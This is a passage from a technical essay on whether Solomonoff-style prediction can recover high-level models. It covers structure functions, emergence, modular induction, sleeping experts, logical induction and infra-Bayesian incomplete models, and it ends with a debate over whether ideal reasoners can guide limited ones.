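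The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction is also very weak. Sterkenburg points out that for any computable method, however bad, we can choose a machine and a set of limits that make the method count as an approximation. In his view, the advice then says little more than that we should consider as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it is more useful to accept that every usable method has a restrictive bias, and to work out which situations suit that bias. He applies this to artificial neural networks. Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that networks with randomly chosen settings favour functions with short descriptions, as measured by a common compression method. Sterkenburg thinks this may be an important finding about one particular bias, but sees no need to treat that bias as a stand-in for a universal one.

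A high-level model is a bias of this kind, and often an unusually clear one. The formula for the tennis ball assumes that only the drop height and the springiness matter, and its error budget shows where that assumption begins to fail. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that Solomonoff induction may do worse than other methods on short records and specific problems, because most of its guarantees contain constants that become unimportant only when the record is long. Predicting the ball's next bounce from twenty earlier ones is an example of both.

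## Recovering levels from hypotheses that have none

An unlimited flat predictor can forecast tides, bounces and the drift of continents, although none of its hypotheses is at a higher level than any other. A geologist with such a predictor might still want to extract the theory of plate tectonics from it, to teach or to apply to another planet. The theory would have to be somewhere inside programs that only output observations.

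### Deutsch's oracle

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch argues that even perfect prediction is no substitute for explanation. He imagines an oracle that gives the result of any experiment without explaining it. If engineers described a spaceship and a test flight, the oracle could tell them that the ship would explode on take-off, but it couldn't design the ship or tell them how to prevent the explosion. To prevent it, they would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work.

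The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks this is a strong objection to Solomonoff induction as an ideal of reasoning. A program could have nearly all the weight and still be almost as hard to understand as the world, for example because it simulates the whole world. In some sense the program would contain the fact that the world obeys general relativity. But Ngo suggests that getting this fact out of the program might be harder than discovering it by studying the world.

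Deutsch's oracle is more helpful than Solomonoff induction in one way, because it accepts any experiment, while a Solomonoff predictor only continues the record it has. Engineers could submit thousands of slightly different ship designs and see which would survive. But this would be ordinary experimental science, only faster and cheaper, and the engineers would still have to find the explanation themselves.

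This difficulty is not apparent in the harbour example because its programs are short enough to read. A program that simulates the Earth from its particles would contain the laws of physics and a starting state, but no code that represents a tectonic plate. Plates would appear only as patterns in the states it computes, and someone would have to know what to look for to find them.

### Families of programs

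Commenting on Ngo's argument, Vaniver argues that we should add up the weights of all the programs that implement roughly the same function instead of looking at single programs, because infinitely many programs compute the same thing and differ only in details such as variable names. Suppose each program combines laws of motion, of type A or type B, with a random seed. If the evidence has eliminated 99% of the seeds for A and 99.99% of those for B, then A is now 100 times as probable as B, assuming they started equal. Vaniver expects the programs that survive in a complicated world to have deep similarities.

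Ngo answers that this skips the hard part, working out which functions are roughly the same. He considers this problem unsolved and perhaps unsolvable.

Some families of programs are easy to define because we only have to look at their output. In the harbour, one bit in every pair records the tide, so we can group together all programs that make the tide alternate. But no bit of a webcam's record records where Africa is, so we would have to define a family of programs that "contain plate tectonics" by how they work inside. That is harder, because there is no general method for checking whether two programs always give the same output, and no agreed definition of when two programs are roughly the same.

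Another commenter, TAG, points out that completely different algorithms can produce equivalent results. One program could predict motion along the San Andreas fault by simulating the flow of rock, another by rotating rigid plates about their poles, and a third by looking up satellite measurements in a table. Their predictions might agree to within a few per cent, but only the second program contains the theory the geologist wants.

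Vaniver accepts Ngo's objections and divides the remaining work into two problems: how to treat a model as a family of programs, and how to find new candidates after the evidence has eliminated too many old ones. Solomonoff induction avoids the first problem and solves the second trivially, by including every program from the start. Vaniver also suggests that a reasoner with unlimited computing power would see no point in grouping programs, because adding up all their predictions already expresses its uncertainty. If so, only reasoners with limited computing power, which includes all real ones, need the families.

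### The Kolmogorov structure function

The closest thing to a formal solution starts from the record of observations instead of the programs. In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed using finite sets as models. A model of a string x is any finite set of strings that includes x. The length of the model, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that lists every member of the set S and then stops. If the set has |S| members, it takes log₂|S| more bits to specify which of them is x. The *structure function* gives the smallest number of these remaining bits for each permitted model length a:

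h(a) = the smallest log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ a.

Kolmogorov left only a few lines about this. Vereshchagin and Vitányi print a translation of them in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* and work out the theory. They give the example of sending a picture of rain over a connection with limited capacity. The sender can say that it is a picture of rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. The model is the set of all such pictures, and the remaining bits specify where the drops are in this one.

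One way to describe x is to describe a set S that contains it, which takes K(S) bits, and then pick x out of S, which takes log₂|S| bits. The total can't be less than K(x), the length of the shortest program for x, by more than a small constant. A set that reaches this minimum is *sufficient*. The simplest sufficient set captures all the regularities in x, and the bits that pick x out of it are noise.

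Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove that, among the sets containing x whose descriptions stay within a given length, the smallest is one in which x looks as typical as possible, up to a small error. Searching for small sets is therefore also a way to search for models that fit well. The search can keep finding better models, but no method can approximate how well they fit.

### A string with 250 ones

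Suppose that a string of 1,000 bits contains exactly 250 ones, and that the shortest program that generates it is 200 bits long. For simplicity, we can assume that specifying the numbers 1,000 and 250 takes 10 bits each, with no other overhead. There are about 2⁸⁰⁶ such strings, so knowing the number of ones reduces the remaining description from 1,000 bits to about 806.

| Model | Length of model | Bits remaining | Total |
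|---|---|---|---|
| Any string of 1,000 bits | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| A string with 250 ones | 20 | 806 | 826 |
| The same, with 100 bits of x's position in the list | 120 | 706 | 826 |
| The same, with 179 bits of x's position in the list | 199 | 627 | 826 |
| The output of this generator | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Between 20 and 199 bits, these models improve only by specifying more of x's position in the list of strings with 250 ones. Each extra bit halves the set, so the total description stays at 826 bits and the model captures no new regularity. At 200 bits, the model can specify the generator, and the remaining description falls from 627 bits to zero.

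The total falls twice, each time corresponding to a different model of the same data. The high-level model is the set of strings with 250 ones, a macrostate like the set of arrangements with two particles on the left of the box. The generator is a low-level model that specifies every bit.

However, the table includes only a few kinds of set, and the structure function allows any kind. One such set contains every string that some 200-bit program prints within a million steps. It has at most 2²⁰⁰ members, and x is one of them if its generator is fast enough. Describing this set might take about 40 bits, because the description only has to specify the two limits and a short procedure for running the programs. At most 200 more bits would then be needed to identify x, instead of the 786 we would get at 40 bits by counting ones.

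Both drops now come within the first 40 bits. The theory can't reliably distinguish drops so close together, because its results hold only up to small errors and depend on the choice of machine. At this resolution the two form a single drop, which corresponds to the model "the output of some short, fast program". The generator's 200 bits count as noise. The structure function therefore doesn't clearly pick out either of the levels we started with.

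The same thing happens to any record that a short program can produce in a reasonable time. A theorem in Vereshchagin and Shen's *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) links the structure function to running time. The function can drop late, at a model length of 200 bits for example, only if the short programs for the record all take an enormous time, longer than nearly every shorter program that ever stops. The *busy beaver* function gives the longest finite running time of any program up to a given length, and it grows faster than any function that a computer can calculate.

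One way to keep both drops in the example is to make the generator slow enough. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that every curve whose total never rises matches the structure function of some string, up to a small error, so strings with the curve in the table exist. The other way is to restrict which sets count as models. For example, we could require a quick way to check whether a string belongs to the set. Counting the ones in a string is quick, and so is comparing it with the generator's output. Checking whether any 200-bit program prints it could take 2²⁰⁰ runs, so this rule would exclude the problematic set of strings that such programs print. But the levels that appear would then depend partly on which rule we choose.

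### Emergence as a series of drops

Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, use the structure function to define emergence, the appearance of new properties in a complex system. By their definition, a record shows emergence if its structure function has several drops. Each drop marks a model that captures regularities that simpler models miss, and the drop's height measures how much more of the record the new model explains. In the table, the total drops first by 184 bits and then by 626.

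One of their theorems is the best available reply to Ngo. It implies that anyone who has the record can find the model at each drop from two numbers, the model's length and the size of its set. That person runs all programs of that length in parallel until one lists a set that is small enough and includes the record. For a record of a billion bits, each number takes about 30 bits. A program that reproduces the record therefore implicitly contains all of these models, and about 60 bits are enough to identify one.

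This is not much help in practice. A search for a 1,000-bit model would run up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs with no limit on time. If it succeeded, it would produce a program that lists strings, and the geologist would still have to recognise that program as plate tectonics.

Bédard and Bergeron summarise another theorem as showing that the more complex models almost completely specify the simpler ones. This is true if the drops are close together. By the theorem, someone who has a more complex model can recover a simpler one using extra information no longer than the gap in length between that simpler model and the one before it. If a 1,000-bit model follows a 20-bit one, the gap is 980 bits, so the theorem guarantees almost no saving when recovering the 1,000-bit model from a more complex one.

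The paper's main example is a simulated gas on a square grid. Particles move left, right, up or down. They pass through one another and reverse when they hit a wall. The record gives the number of particles at each site at each step, and a pseudorandom number generator sets their starting positions and directions. A simple model is the set of all histories with the same grid and the same numbers of particles and steps. A deeper model adds the generator, and a still deeper one might explain the seed by which keys the programmer likes to press.

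They call whatever a model leaves unexplained its *boundary conditions*. These include starting positions and measured constants such as coefficients of friction, which a molecular theory might explain. Another such constant is the tennis ball's springiness, which might be derivable from a detailed model of rubber and felt.

Bédard and Bergeron acknowledge that the series of drops they draw for the gas is a conjecture. The theorem about running time gives a reason to doubt it. An ordinary computer can run this simulation quickly from a short program and a seed, so "the output of some short, fast program" is again a sufficient model, and it has a very short description. The whole series would then merge into one early drop at the resolution of the theory.

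The models at the drops also differ from levels as the term is used here. Each is a single set for a single record, and Bédard and Bergeron point out that it need not sort any other records, whereas a coarse-graining map would. The set at a later drop also need not lie inside the set at an earlier one. The structure function doesn't test whether a description is closed, either. Knowing that a record has 250 ones saves 184 bits, but doesn't give a law for how that number will change.

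### Where the drops come

No program can compute the structure function. A program can keep finding smaller sets, and its estimates will eventually be correct, but nobody can tell when. Bédard and Bergeron compare this to science, in which a better theory can always replace the current one. The function also depends on the choice of machine, which can change the length of every model by up to a fixed amount. This hardly matters for drops of millions of bits, but it could create or remove a drop of a few dozen bits.

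Late drops are also very unlikely in nature. Vereshchagin and Shen report that the probability of a random process with a short description producing a string with no well-fitting model of up to n bits is about 2⁻ⁿ, times a factor that grows as a power of the string's length. For the slow version of the 200-bit generator, this is about 2⁻¹⁹⁹ times that factor. Bédard and Bergeron accept that the universe, at 14 billion years old, seems too young for the computations that late drops require. They suggest that the information could have been present in the universe's initial conditions, or that natural systems may have only shallow models.

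Vereshchagin and Shen, whom Bédard and Bergeron quote, draw a more pessimistic conclusion. Suppose someone restores old recordings by finding the simplest sufficient model of each and discarding the rest as noise. If the models are complex, two unrelated recordings could yield the same information, namely facts about which programs eventually stop. They write that this "looks like a failure" and suggest allowing only certain kinds of model. Bédard and Bergeron reply that the two models should share information because both recordings must have come from a very long computation. That may be consistent, but it doesn't help recover the music.

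The drops also need not match the levels that scientists use, because an important theory can save very few bits in most people's observations. Whether plate tectonics produces a drop depends on the record. The model of DeMets and colleagues uses 72 numbers to fit about 2,200 measurements. If each number takes 15 bits to specify, the model takes 1,080 bits plus the length of the theory. If it saves 5 bits on each measurement, it saves about 11,000 bits, which would make a clear drop in a geologist's table of data. In a lifetime of webcam video, plate motion would save hardly any bits, far fewer than the regularities of faces, walls and lighting.

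### Modular induction

Since levels are so hard to find afterwards, another approach is to require hypotheses to have them from the start. *Modular induction*, proposed in 2025, is an attempt to describe the world using separate parts that people would recognise as concepts. The motive is AI safety, since giving a machine a goal about diamonds, for example, would require finding the part of its world model that represents them. The proposal contains three attempts at such a description, all for a motionless world in which every atom is visible.

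The first attempt uses patterns in the Game of Life that never change, such as the "beehive", a ring of six live cells. The method stores each repeated pattern once and replaces every copy with a pointer to it. Larger patterns can contain pointers to smaller ones. The method chooses the shortest file that reproduces the grid exactly. This gives a hierarchy of parts, but only for patterns that repeat exactly. No two oak trees have the same arrangement of atoms, so the method would never find the concept of an oak.

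The second attempt is to store a prototype of each concept and count the extra bits needed to turn it into each instance. The shortest description then has a single concept, the whole world, with one instance. A single program can share code between all its parts, so dividing it up can't make the total shorter.

The third attempt therefore limits the length of each concept. A concept is now a short program that produces instances and can call on simpler concepts. For example, a program for oak leaves might produce an average leaf unless it receives extra bits that describe an unusual one. But this limit has a loophole, because one of the short programs could be an interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives as input.

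Suppose the shortest program for some world has 10,000 bits, the best division into concepts takes 10,500, and no concept may be longer than 500. A 300-bit interpreter is within the limit and can take the entire 10,000-bit program as input. The total is 10,300 bits, 200 fewer than the division into concepts. Limiting the length of the input would prevent this, but some things in the world may be too complicated to describe in short pieces. The author doesn't know how to exclude interpreters or how to choose the limit, and recommends looking for a new formalism.

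One commenter objects that the limit may be unnecessary, because an efficient description of the world would probably reuse the same pieces of code many times and so already be roughly modular. The commenter cites some success in finding recognisable concepts inside trained neural networks. This is encouraging for those networks, but the problem of finding the parts of a program that doesn't label them remains.

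The same commenter says that cellular automata are a poor test because statistical properties such as temperature are useless for analysing them. This is too sweeping. Bédard and Bergeron's gas is a kind of cellular automaton that conserves the number of particles, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for most of the elementary rules. But it's a fair criticism of looking only for repeated shapes. All three attempts have to reproduce every atom, whereas a macrostate leaves out most of the detail. The author similarly suspects, at the end, that the answer may be to discard uninteresting detail instead of compressing everything.

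### Whether simple worlds have levels

Thane Ruthenis argued in 2025 that levels should be common in simple worlds. If a world's high-level history follows simple laws, we can describe that history first and then add corrections for the details. This saves bits whenever several low-level variables share information. For example, if two records of 1,000 bits share 300 bits, describing them separately takes 2,000 bits, but describing the shared part once reduces the total to 1,700. Worlds with many levels would then have shorter descriptions than similar worlds without them. If simpler worlds are more probable, as they are under Solomonoff induction, we should expect to live in a world with levels.

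A commenter objected that if the lowest-level laws and the initial state are simple, together they already generate the whole history, and describing higher levels doesn't make the program any shorter. Ruthenis tried several replies and then conceded the point for deterministic worlds. A history could have one simple moment and be chaotic for the rest of time, and its description would be just as short.

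He then proposed a fix based on chaos. Suppose particle positions are real numbers with endless digits. Bédard and Bergeron show that, in a chaotic system, each further step of prediction requires a fixed number of extra bits about the initial state. In the pinball game, errors grow fivefold at each collision, so each collision requires log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 more bits, and 1,000 collisions require about 2,300. The description of the initial state therefore gets longer as we extend the history. Ruthenis argues that describing a later high-level structure can be a short way to specify some of these digits, because many small details had to be just right for it to form. Worlds that remain orderly would then have shorter descriptions after all.

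The commenter found it odd that a simple later state could determine the whole past, since systems usually become simple by losing information. Ruthenis answered that the basic laws of physics appear to be reversible, so in principle a complete later state does determine the earlier ones. The repair also requires that the digits of the initial state have no short description. The commenter noted that such a description would probably be shorter than any that used high-level structure. The commenter added that if high-level structure is what makes a world probable, it is surprising that the fundamental laws are so simple.

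The commenter also asked why Ruthenis counts the length of the full history, noise included, instead of the length of its simplest sufficient model. If only the model's length counted, the argument would fail for a world that starts as pure noise and has simple laws, because the simplest sufficient model would contain only the laws, and high-level structure would make no difference to its length.

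Ruthenis also argues that creatures who forget details can exist only in worlds where those details don't matter much, and that no creature could survive in a world it couldn't model at all. Another commenter doubts that anyone can prove a useful version of this, and points out that the patterns that help a creature survive in a chaotic world might barely resemble human concepts.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that simpler cellular automata are easier to coarse-grain supports Ruthenis's conclusion better than his own argument does. But the shortest program for a world may still not show its levels. The table that defines rule 146, for example, doesn't describe the blocks of three cells that follow a simple rule of their own.

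## Letting a hypothesis predict only part of what is observed

A tide table is hard to find inside a program that has to reproduce every bit of the record. The alternative is to let the tide table compete on its own, as a partial hypothesis that predicts nothing about the cork. This requires a new scoring rule, because a flat predictor treats any bit a hypothesis leaves unpredicted as if the hypothesis had assigned probability 1/2 to each value.

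### A reasoner smaller than the world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two reasoners. Alexei plays a video game from outside, and he can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to predict and is smaller than it, so she can't store even one complete and accurate model of it. Such a model would also have to include Emmy and the model itself.

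Many of the usual guarantees for Bayesian prediction assume that the true process is among the hypotheses, so they suit Alexei better than Emmy. Suppose that a coin is fair, but Emmy has room for only two hypotheses: that it lands heads 25% of the time and that it lands heads 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 75% hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, so Emmy favours one hypothesis by about 3¹⁰, or 59,000 to 1. If the tosses continue, the hypothesis she favours keeps changing forever. Her total loss is never more than 1 bit above that of the better hypothesis, but she spends most of her time nearly certain of something false. Demski and Garrabrant list this endless switching among the problems that can arise when the true process is not among the hypotheses. Emmy's probabilities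 may also be badly calibrated, and she may get causes wrong.

A partial hypothesis can be true and still small enough for Emmy to use. She may never have room for a correct account of everything in the harbour, but "high and low tide alternate" takes only a few words.

People also seem to use partial hypotheses at several levels. According to Demski and Garrabrant, it is as though we had several models of the same world, some more accurate than others, and had to rely mainly on the rougher ones because our processing power is limited. We then have to decide when to switch to a more accurate model, and to translate between models that don't match exactly. A contradiction between two models may be harmless, since high-level models are only approximations, or it may mean that one of them needs revision. Demski and Garrabrant say that standard probabilistic reasoning doesn't account for this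 very well. A better account would need a way to score partial hypotheses, a map between levels and a rule for switching between them.

### Sleeping experts

In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997) worked out how to score predictors that sometimes abstain. They call any source of predictions an *expert*, which is *awake* in the rounds when it predicts and *asleep* in the others. One of their examples is sorting news articles into categories such as politics and sports. With one expert for each word, there might be 100,000 experts, but only those whose words appear in an article need to be awake for it.

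Each expert has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In each round, the combined probability that the next bit is 1 is the weighted average over the awake experts:

combined probability = (sum of weight × expert's probability) / (sum of weights).

Once the bit is known, each awake expert's weight changes as follows:

new weight = old weight × (probability the expert gave to the actual bit) / (probability the combined prediction gave to it).

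The weights of sleeping experts stay the same. *Sleeping Experts*, a set of lecture slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, explains this by treating a sleeping expert as if it had made the same prediction as the awake experts as a group. The fraction in the update rule is then 1.

We can rerun the harbour record with this rule. The fine and random programs still predict both bits of every look, but the coarse program now predicts only the tide. As before, the weights of the fine, coarse and random programs start in the ratio 1 : 8 : 32. After the first tide, they are 4%, 32% and 64%. When the cork's bit arrives, the coarse program's weight stays at 32%, and the remaining 68% is redivided between the fine and random programs.

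| Expert | Start | After 4 looks | After 10 looks | After 10 looks, if the coarse program has to guess the cork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 2.4% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 99.2% |
| Coarse | 19.5% | 60.4% | 62.2% | 0.8% |
| Random | 78.0% | 4.4% | 0.001% | 0.003% |

The coarse expert ends with most of the weight, although its tide predictions haven't changed. The fine and coarse experts are both right about the tide, so these weights don't measure how likely each expert is to be right. Freund and colleagues treat the weights simply as numbers, because their method makes no assumptions about where the data come from.

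The update rule also limits how much worse the combined prediction can do than any one expert. Suppose there are 1,024 experts with equal starting weights of 1/1,024. An expert's final weight is its starting weight times the fractions from all the rounds when it was awake. No weight can exceed 1, so the product of these fractions can't exceed 1,024. The logarithm of this product is the combined prediction's total loss over those rounds minus the expert's, so the difference is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. This limit is the same even if the expert is awake for a million rounds, and it doesn't depend on what happens while the expert is asleep.

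An expert gains almost no weight by predicting only the bits that the other experts also predict well, because its weight grows only when it gives the actual bit a higher probability than the combined prediction does. An expert that never wakes keeps its starting weight but never affects a prediction.

Abstaining also lets us build a complete hypothesis from small parts. Suppose we want to predict each bit from the previous five. There are 32 patterns of five bits, and a complete hypothesis must predict the next bit after each one, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, complete hypotheses. Freund and colleagues replace them with 64 experts. Each expert always predicts the same bit after one particular pattern and abstains otherwise, so only two make predictions in any round. This gives the same limit on the expected number of mistakes as using all 4.3 billion complete hypotheses.

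Combining several experts adds a penalty. If exactly one member of a team of four is awake in each round, the penalty for the whole team is at most 4 × log₂(1,024/4) = 32 bits. This is often much less than the penalty for considering every possible team separately.

The method has no map between levels. If the coarse expert gives high tide a probability of 90% and a finer expert gives it 10%, the algorithm averages the two without flagging the disagreement. The coarse variable must also be one of the bits in the record, as the tide is in the harbour example. For a webcam's video of a bouncing ball, someone would still have to supply the coarse-graining map by hand.

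### Logical induction

Even someone who has the right low-level model may not know what it implies, as Bob found when he tried to use physics to explain the missing diamond. Standard probability theory rules this out by requiring people to be certain of every logical consequence of what they are certain of. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, drops this requirement. Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as an early attempt at a counterpart of Solomonoff induction that includes uncertainty about mathematics.

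Logical induction works like a prediction market where traders buy and sell shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is proved true, and its price is the market's probability for that sentence. The traders are all the betting rules that a computer can run in a reasonable time. The market has to set its prices so that no trader that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

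A trader may bet on as few sentences as it likes. Suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for shares in sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is 7", but only one in ten is true. A trader who sells one share in each receives 20 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, for a profit of about $100 over 1,000 sentences. The market has to correct the price eventually, or the trader's profits would grow without limit. The trader doesn't need to predict whether any other sentence is true, and ignoring those sentences doesn't affect its profits.

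Some traders don't need an opinion on whether the sentences they trade are true. If "A or B" is cheaper than A, a trader can buy the first and sell the second, and can't lose whichever sentences are true. Trades like this can make models at two levels agree. Suppose the market prices "one of the four thieves took the diamond" at 2.7 in a million, and each of the four separate claims at one in a million. If the thieves work alone, the prices of the four claims should add up to the price of the first, so a trader can buy the first and sell the other four. But this works only if the market can prove the relation between the levels from sentences already stated, so the market enforces a coarse-graining map but does not find one.

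Logical induction also explains why a coarse model is useful to someone who already has a fine one. A trader profits by moving a price in the right direction before a proof settles the question. If the atom-by-atom calculation would take a million years, a trader who uses the rebound formula can profit today, even though the calculation will eventually give an answer at least as good. Solomonoff induction ignores running time, so a quick approximation has no such advantage there.

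A new theory gets no credit for explaining known facts, because shares in them already cost $1. A trader who proposed plate tectonics after the survey of magnetic stripes would earn nothing from explaining the stripes. This protects the market from theories designed to fit old data, but most scientists would say it is too strict.

A logical inductor is not a hierarchy of models. One commenter in an online discussion of hierarchical world models describes it as keeping track of every approximation in a very large class, and doubts that a hierarchy would naturally emerge from such a mixture, since a general problem may get a general solution. The commenter suggests that questions at several scales and a sharp limit on storage might encourage specialised models, because there would be no room for many similar special cases. Even then, the commenter expects the best solution to look nothing like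 the laws of physics as we know them. Nobody has proved this, but the definition of a logical inductor gives no reason to expect otherwise, since it limits the profits of every trader without requiring the successful ones to use levels.

### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

A third approach drops the requirement that a hypothesis give exact probabilities. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, defines an *incomplete model* as a convex set of probability distributions over all possible records. A set is *convex* if any weighted average of two of its members is also a member. Within the set, each distribution gives definite probabilities, but the model gives no probability for which distribution is the right one. (Economists call uncertainty of this second kind *Knightian*, after Frank Knight.)

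The claim that a tennis ball will rebound to between 135 and 147 cm is easy to write in this form. If H is the height of the rebound in centimetres, the model is

M = the set of all distributions μ for which μ(135 ≤ H ≤ 147) = 1.

The set includes a distribution that gives 141 cm a probability of 1 and one that spreads its probability evenly over the range. Its distributions can assign any probabilities to the sound of the bounce and the weather outside, so the model predicts neither. The set is convex because if two distributions both give the range a probability of 1, so does any average of them. A weaker version could require a probability of at least 95%, and that set is also convex.

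*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) points out that when there are only two outcomes, 0 and 1, a closed convex set of distributions is just an interval, because each distribution is fixed by its probability of 1. A flat predictor could not use the statement "The coin lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time" as it stood, but it can now be expressed as the interval from 0.50 to 0.75 for each toss.

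Kosoy's main theorem constructs a forecaster for any list of incomplete models that meet some technical conditions. The list can be infinite, as long as the models can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. With probability 1, the forecaster's predictions get closer and closer to every model on the list that contains the true process. How far a forecast is from a model depends on how much probability we would have to move, and how far, to make the forecast fit the model. For example, if a forecast gives a 2% chance to a rebound of 149 cm and the rest to heights within the range, we would have to move 2% of the probability by 2 cm. So if the rebounds stay within the range, the forecaster eventually puts nearly all its probability in the range or very close to it, even without a true hypothesis about the atoms, the sound or the weather.

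The theorem guarantees convergence but doesn't by itself limit the total error along the way. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves that a version of Solomonoff induction has such a limit for models made of computable intervals. The limit depends on the length of a description of the intervals, so it is small for a partial claim with a short description, even if the rest of the record is very complicated.

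We can get such a limit by imagining a second predictor that copies the first but moves any probability outside the interval to the nearest end. If the true probability is always inside the interval, these corrections reduce the expected loss. The second predictor needs only the first one's probabilities and a rule for the interval, so if the first can include the second as a hypothesis, the second's weight depends on the length of that rule. By dominance, the first predictor's total loss can exceed the second's by at most this length in bits. For a 100-bit tide rule, the limit on the total squared error is again about 35, but here the predictor sees the whole record, with all nine corks.

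This argument doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because no program can copy its predictions. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. It avoids paradoxes by answering at random where any definite answer would be wrong. With such a device, the predictor can be one of its own hypotheses. But Demski and Garrabrant note that reasoners based on reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power, so Emmy couldn't use this method.

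Incomplete models can represent the relation between a summary and what it summarises, which Solomonoff induction ignores. In the harbour, the fine program is a single distribution, and "the tide alternates" is a set that contains it. The 9-bit program that treats the tide as a coin flip is not in this set, although it predicted the first four looks equally well. Two models contradict each other if their sets have no distribution in common, for example if one predicts a rebound between 135 and 147 cm and the other predicts 160 cm. But all these sets contain distributions over the same observations, so a model stated in other terms, such as the motion of plates, again needs a coarse-graining map from somewhere else.

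Kosoy and others have since developed incomplete models into a theory of learning and decision called *infra-Bayesianism*. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which now carries a warning that its notation is out of date, says the theory is meant to solve the problem of the true hypothesis missing from the list. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer overview, describes a *minimax* decision rule, which is to choose the action whose worst expected result, over all the distributions in the set, is the least bad. Suppose someone has to guess the rebound, knowing only that it will be between 135 and 147 cm, and pays $1 for each centimetre of error. Under the minimax rule, they should guess 141, because the expected payment is then at most $6. If they guessed 138, it could be as much as $9.

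The minimax rule can be too cautious. Someone who has watched the ball rebound to 137 cm twenty times should guess about 137, but a model that contains only the official range gives 141. The theory allows a more specific model to replace this one if the evidence supports it, provided that the more specific model is on the list of hypotheses.

### Switching between levels

All these methods let a coarse model leave out details without penalty, but none of them provides a way to decide when a finer model is worth the extra computation. Freund and colleagues come closest. To handle cases where the best expert changes over time, they create copies of each expert that are awake only during particular stretches of rounds. The combined prediction then does nearly as well as someone who knew in advance when to switch experts, even if the number of switches is unknown. Although this creates infinitely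 many sleeping experts, a shortcut keeps the computation in each round proportional to the number of original experts.

This kind of switching is based on past results. Someone about to drop a tennis ball from 10 m needs to account for air resistance before seeing the simple formula fail. To decide that, they need to know the range in which the formula works and how long the better calculation takes. The weights contain neither piece of information, and an expert's score is the same whether it takes a second or a year to produce a prediction.

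One commenter on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that models can differ without being higher or lower than one another. Someone could group people by family, organisation or ideology, and each grouping might be best for different questions. Another commenter cites work by Paul Davis on combining models for military use. Davis warns that people usually develop the more detailed components for a particular purpose and rely on assumptions that they don't always write down, so the components can't simply be combined. A scoring rule for predictions doesn't solve this practical version of the translation problem.

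Machine-learning researchers have tried to build several levels into learned models of the world, with mixed results. A 2026 paper on hierarchical planning reported that adding a level raised the success rate on one task from 17% to 61%, whereas a 2024 study of hierarchical world models found no advantage over flat methods. The levels in this work are mostly time scales, with one model predicting the next moment and another predicting many steps ahead. A longer time step can make planning easier because it leaves fewer steps. But the length of the time step is independent of how coarse the description is, since a model could predict the position of every atom once an hour, or the volume of a gas a thousand times a second.

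### Can an ideal guide a limited reasoner?

Some critics think it is a mistake to start from an ideal predictor and then look for ways to make it usable. In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo argues that the supposed ideal version of a process can be a different kind of thing from the process itself. His example is Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists only of a giant lookup table. If the table contained the best response to every series of inputs for the next million years, Blockhead would behave perfectly for that long. But studying it would teach us little about reasoning, because it doesn't reason. Ngo thinks the same is true of Solomonoff induction, which simulates every possible universe.

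He also imagines a literal-minded student who tries to imitate the ideal. She offers to consider every far-fetched hypothesis, to make each one a description of the entire universe, and to calculate her probabilities to as many digits as possible. Her teacher tells her not to bother, because incomplete hypotheses and rough probabilities are good enough, and she can use common sense to decide when to update them. Ngo objects that her reasoning would then depend mostly on common sense, yet the ideal would be credited for it.

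A commenter on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* argues more precisely that the ideal is usually a rule such as "search all the strategies that someone could actually carry out and follow the best ones", which nobody could carry out. If averaging over models or preferring simple ones is useful, and a computer can do it, then some practical strategy already does it. The ideal therefore only shows what could be gained by doing these things in a way that no computer can. To the commenter, saying that a practical strategy approximates the ideal is like saying that a strong chess player approximates the rule "consult all possible chess players and give more weight to those with better results". The player may make the same moves as the rule without following it, even roughly.

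Several readers defend ideals by comparing them with successful ones in other fields. One, replying to Ngo, mentions the Carnot engine, which has the highest efficiency possible for a heat engine working between two given temperatures. Its equations don't improve a car by themselves, but a good engine designer should know them. Another reader says sarcastically that if we can't learn from limits, we should also give up thermodynamics, linear approximations and the standard way of comparing algorithms by their running times on very large inputs. A third answers that these methods work surprisingly well, but that people should check them again in each new field. For example, the matrix-multiplication algorithms that are fastest in the limit are impractical for any matrix people actually use.

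The same dispute appears in the replies to the commenter on *Embedded World-Models*. One reader points to chess, where a shortened version of the perfect search works well. The commenter replies that an ideal can be approximated in many ways, some of them very bad, so the fact that a method approximates it doesn't explain why the method works. The commenter's example is π, which is the sum of many different infinite series. Ten terms of the series 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …) give 3.04. Ten terms of another, √12 × (1 − 1/(3 × 3) + 1/(5 × 3²) − …), give 3.141591, which is off by about two millionths. Both full series sum to exactly π, so the difference in accuracy must come from the choice of series.

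Another reader replies that an ideal helps people find out why a practical method has failed. In computer vision, for example, it is very difficult to work out exactly how a depth camera has moved, but much easier if we assume that the differences between two images come mainly from simple changes such as shifts and rotations. If the system later makes strange errors, its designers can check that assumption first. The argument is good when we can list the steps from the ideal to the practical method, as we could for the bouncing ball. It is weaker for Solomonoff induction, because its approximations come with no measure of their error.

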